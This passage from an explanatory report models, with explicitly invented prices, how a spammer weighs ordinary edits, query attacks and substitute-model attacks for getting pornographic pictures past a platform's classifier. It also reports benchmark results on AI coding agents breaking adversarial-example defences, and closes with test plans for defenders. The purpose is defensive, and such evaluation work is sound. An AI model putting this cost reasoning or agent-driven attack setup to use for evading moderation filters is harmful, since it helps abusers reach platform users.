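An example shows how these prices affect an attacker's choice. Suppose a spammer wants to get pornographic pictures past a platform and doesn't care which ones. After each failure, the platform closes the account and the spammer tries a new picture from a new account. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the spammer needs $1/p$ attempts per success on average. At $p = 0.30$, that is about 3.3 attempts, of which 2.3 fail.

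The query fee and SimBA's 944 queries are real figures, but all the other prices and success rates below are invented. An account costs $2 and an hour of work costs $50.

- Ordinary edits need no preparation and pass 30% of the time.
- For a substitute attack, the spammer spends ten hours collecting pictures and training a model. The altered pictures pass 80% of the time.
- For a query attack through a vendor's open service, the spammer spends two hours preparing the program and pays $1.42 in fees for each picture. The platform prepares pictures a little differently, so only 70% pass.
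- A query attack on the platform itself takes the same two hours, but the platform flags 943 submissions per picture, and each costs an account.

| Method | Setup | Cost per accepted picture | Total for 10 | Total for 100 | Total for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | $0 | $4.67 | $47 | $467 | $4,667 |
| Queries to an open service | $100 | $2.88 | $129 | $388 | $2,980 |
| Substitute model | $500 | $0.50 | $505 | $550 | $1,000 |
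| Queries to the platform | $100 | $1,886 | $18,960 | $188,700 | $1.9 million |

Edits are cheapest for up to 55 pictures, queries to the open service for 56 to 168, and the substitute for 169 or more. Querying the platform is never the cheapest choice. If no vendor offered a similar open service, the spammer would switch from edits to the substitute at 120 pictures.

This last figure comes from a general rule. If setting up the substitute costs $F$, an account costs $a$, and the edits and the substitute pass with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the substitute is cheaper when the number of pictures is more than

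$$\frac{F}{a\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{q}\right)}$$

Blocking ordinary edits can make gradient-based attacks more attractive to a spammer. In the 2026 audit, colour inversion got about 44% of pictures past Amazon's service and 6.3% past Google's. With the other invented figures unchanged, the spammer would switch to a substitute model after about 244 pictures for Amazon and 17 for Google. Blocking edits still makes the spammer's work more expensive, but a defender who tests the improved filter only against edits would miss the attack that a persistent spammer would now prefer.

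Raising the price of an account has a similar effect. If accounts cost $40 each, edits would be the cheapest method only for a single picture. The substitute attack would cost $1,500 for 100 pictures instead of $550. That might deter many spammers, but the rest would have more reason to prepare carefully.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters most for someone who needs one particular picture to pass. Suppose half of all pictures pass 55% of the time and the other half only 5%. The average is still 30%, and a spammer who switches to a new picture after every failure needs 3.3 attempts on average. An uploader who keeps trying the same picture needs about 1.8 attempts for an easy picture and 20 for a hard one, or 10.9 on average.

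### What coding agents change

Most of the setup cost in the example is skilled work, which an AI agent that writes and runs code might do instead. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples without human help. The paper's agent broke 75% of the defences written as homework-style exercises, but only 13% of the real defences, which were taken from researchers' own code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences.

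The two results rank the models differently, so success on tidy exercises is a poor predictor of success on real code. The figures date from March 2025 and are best treated as a minimum for later agents. Even then, an agent that broke one real defence in five could save an expert a lot of work.

The benchmark's task is harder than the spammer's. It often requires working out why a defence's gradients are useless, whereas the spammer only has to train a substitute and run a standard attack on it. Free libraries already contain the attack, so an agent would mostly collect pictures and connect existing programs. If using an agent cut both setup costs in the example to a tenth, edits would be cheapest for up to five pictures, and the substitute would be cheapest for 17 or more.

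Even with an agent, the spammer still needs accounts and will lose them just as quickly if the agent sends the platform hundreds of near-identical pictures. The agent also has no better information about the platform's thresholds. Easier access to expertise therefore helps most with attacks that people can prepare on their own computers, where the platform can't observe them.

Defenders can use the same agents. A developer could have an agent attack each new version of a filter before release, which may suit companies that would never hire a specialist. But if the agent fails, that doesn't show that other attackers would fail too.

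### Choosing the tests

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a way to automate the choice of which attacks to test against. The owner of a system answers questions about the system, one kind of attacker and the harm that different failures would cause. The program then ranks known attacks by how feasible they are, how often they have worked in published studies and how much damage they would do. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications and report that its rankings agreed well with experts' judgements. But published success rates come largely from laboratory experiments, so a platform should measure for itself how often blurred or inverted pictures get past its classifier, which takes only an afternoon.

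Every test should include ordinary edits because they take so little effort to try. The choice of other attacks to test depends mainly on the attacker's access. In each case, the limit on how much the picture can change should depend on what the attacker needs it to do, such as hold an audience's interest or get past a guard.

Attacks on cameras need separate tests because an attacker can't control exactly what the camera records. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical adversarial examples often work in one frame of a video and fail in the next. Defenders should therefore test with moving objects, and can treat sudden changes in the classifier's label as a warning sign.

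| Situation | Attacks to test, besides ordinary edits | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, including models inside phone apps | Exact-gradient attacks on the model and all its defences, repeated after each retraining; random search in case the gradient misleads | Accuracy under the most damaging change the audience would accept |
| Open API | Query attacks using whatever scores or labels the service returns, with monitoring switched on and harmless queries mixed in; attacks from substitutes | Successes, total and flagged queries, fees and hours of work |
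| Closed platform | Attacks from several public substitutes, published patterns and filters, and pictures that change when the system shrinks them, all sent through the normal upload process | Pictures accepted per account lost; attacks that reviewers find in a random sample of uploads |
| One physical attempt | Printed patches and disguises made on several substitutes, filmed from different distances and in different light; simple masks and coverings | Success on the first attempt, and how often the label changes between frames |
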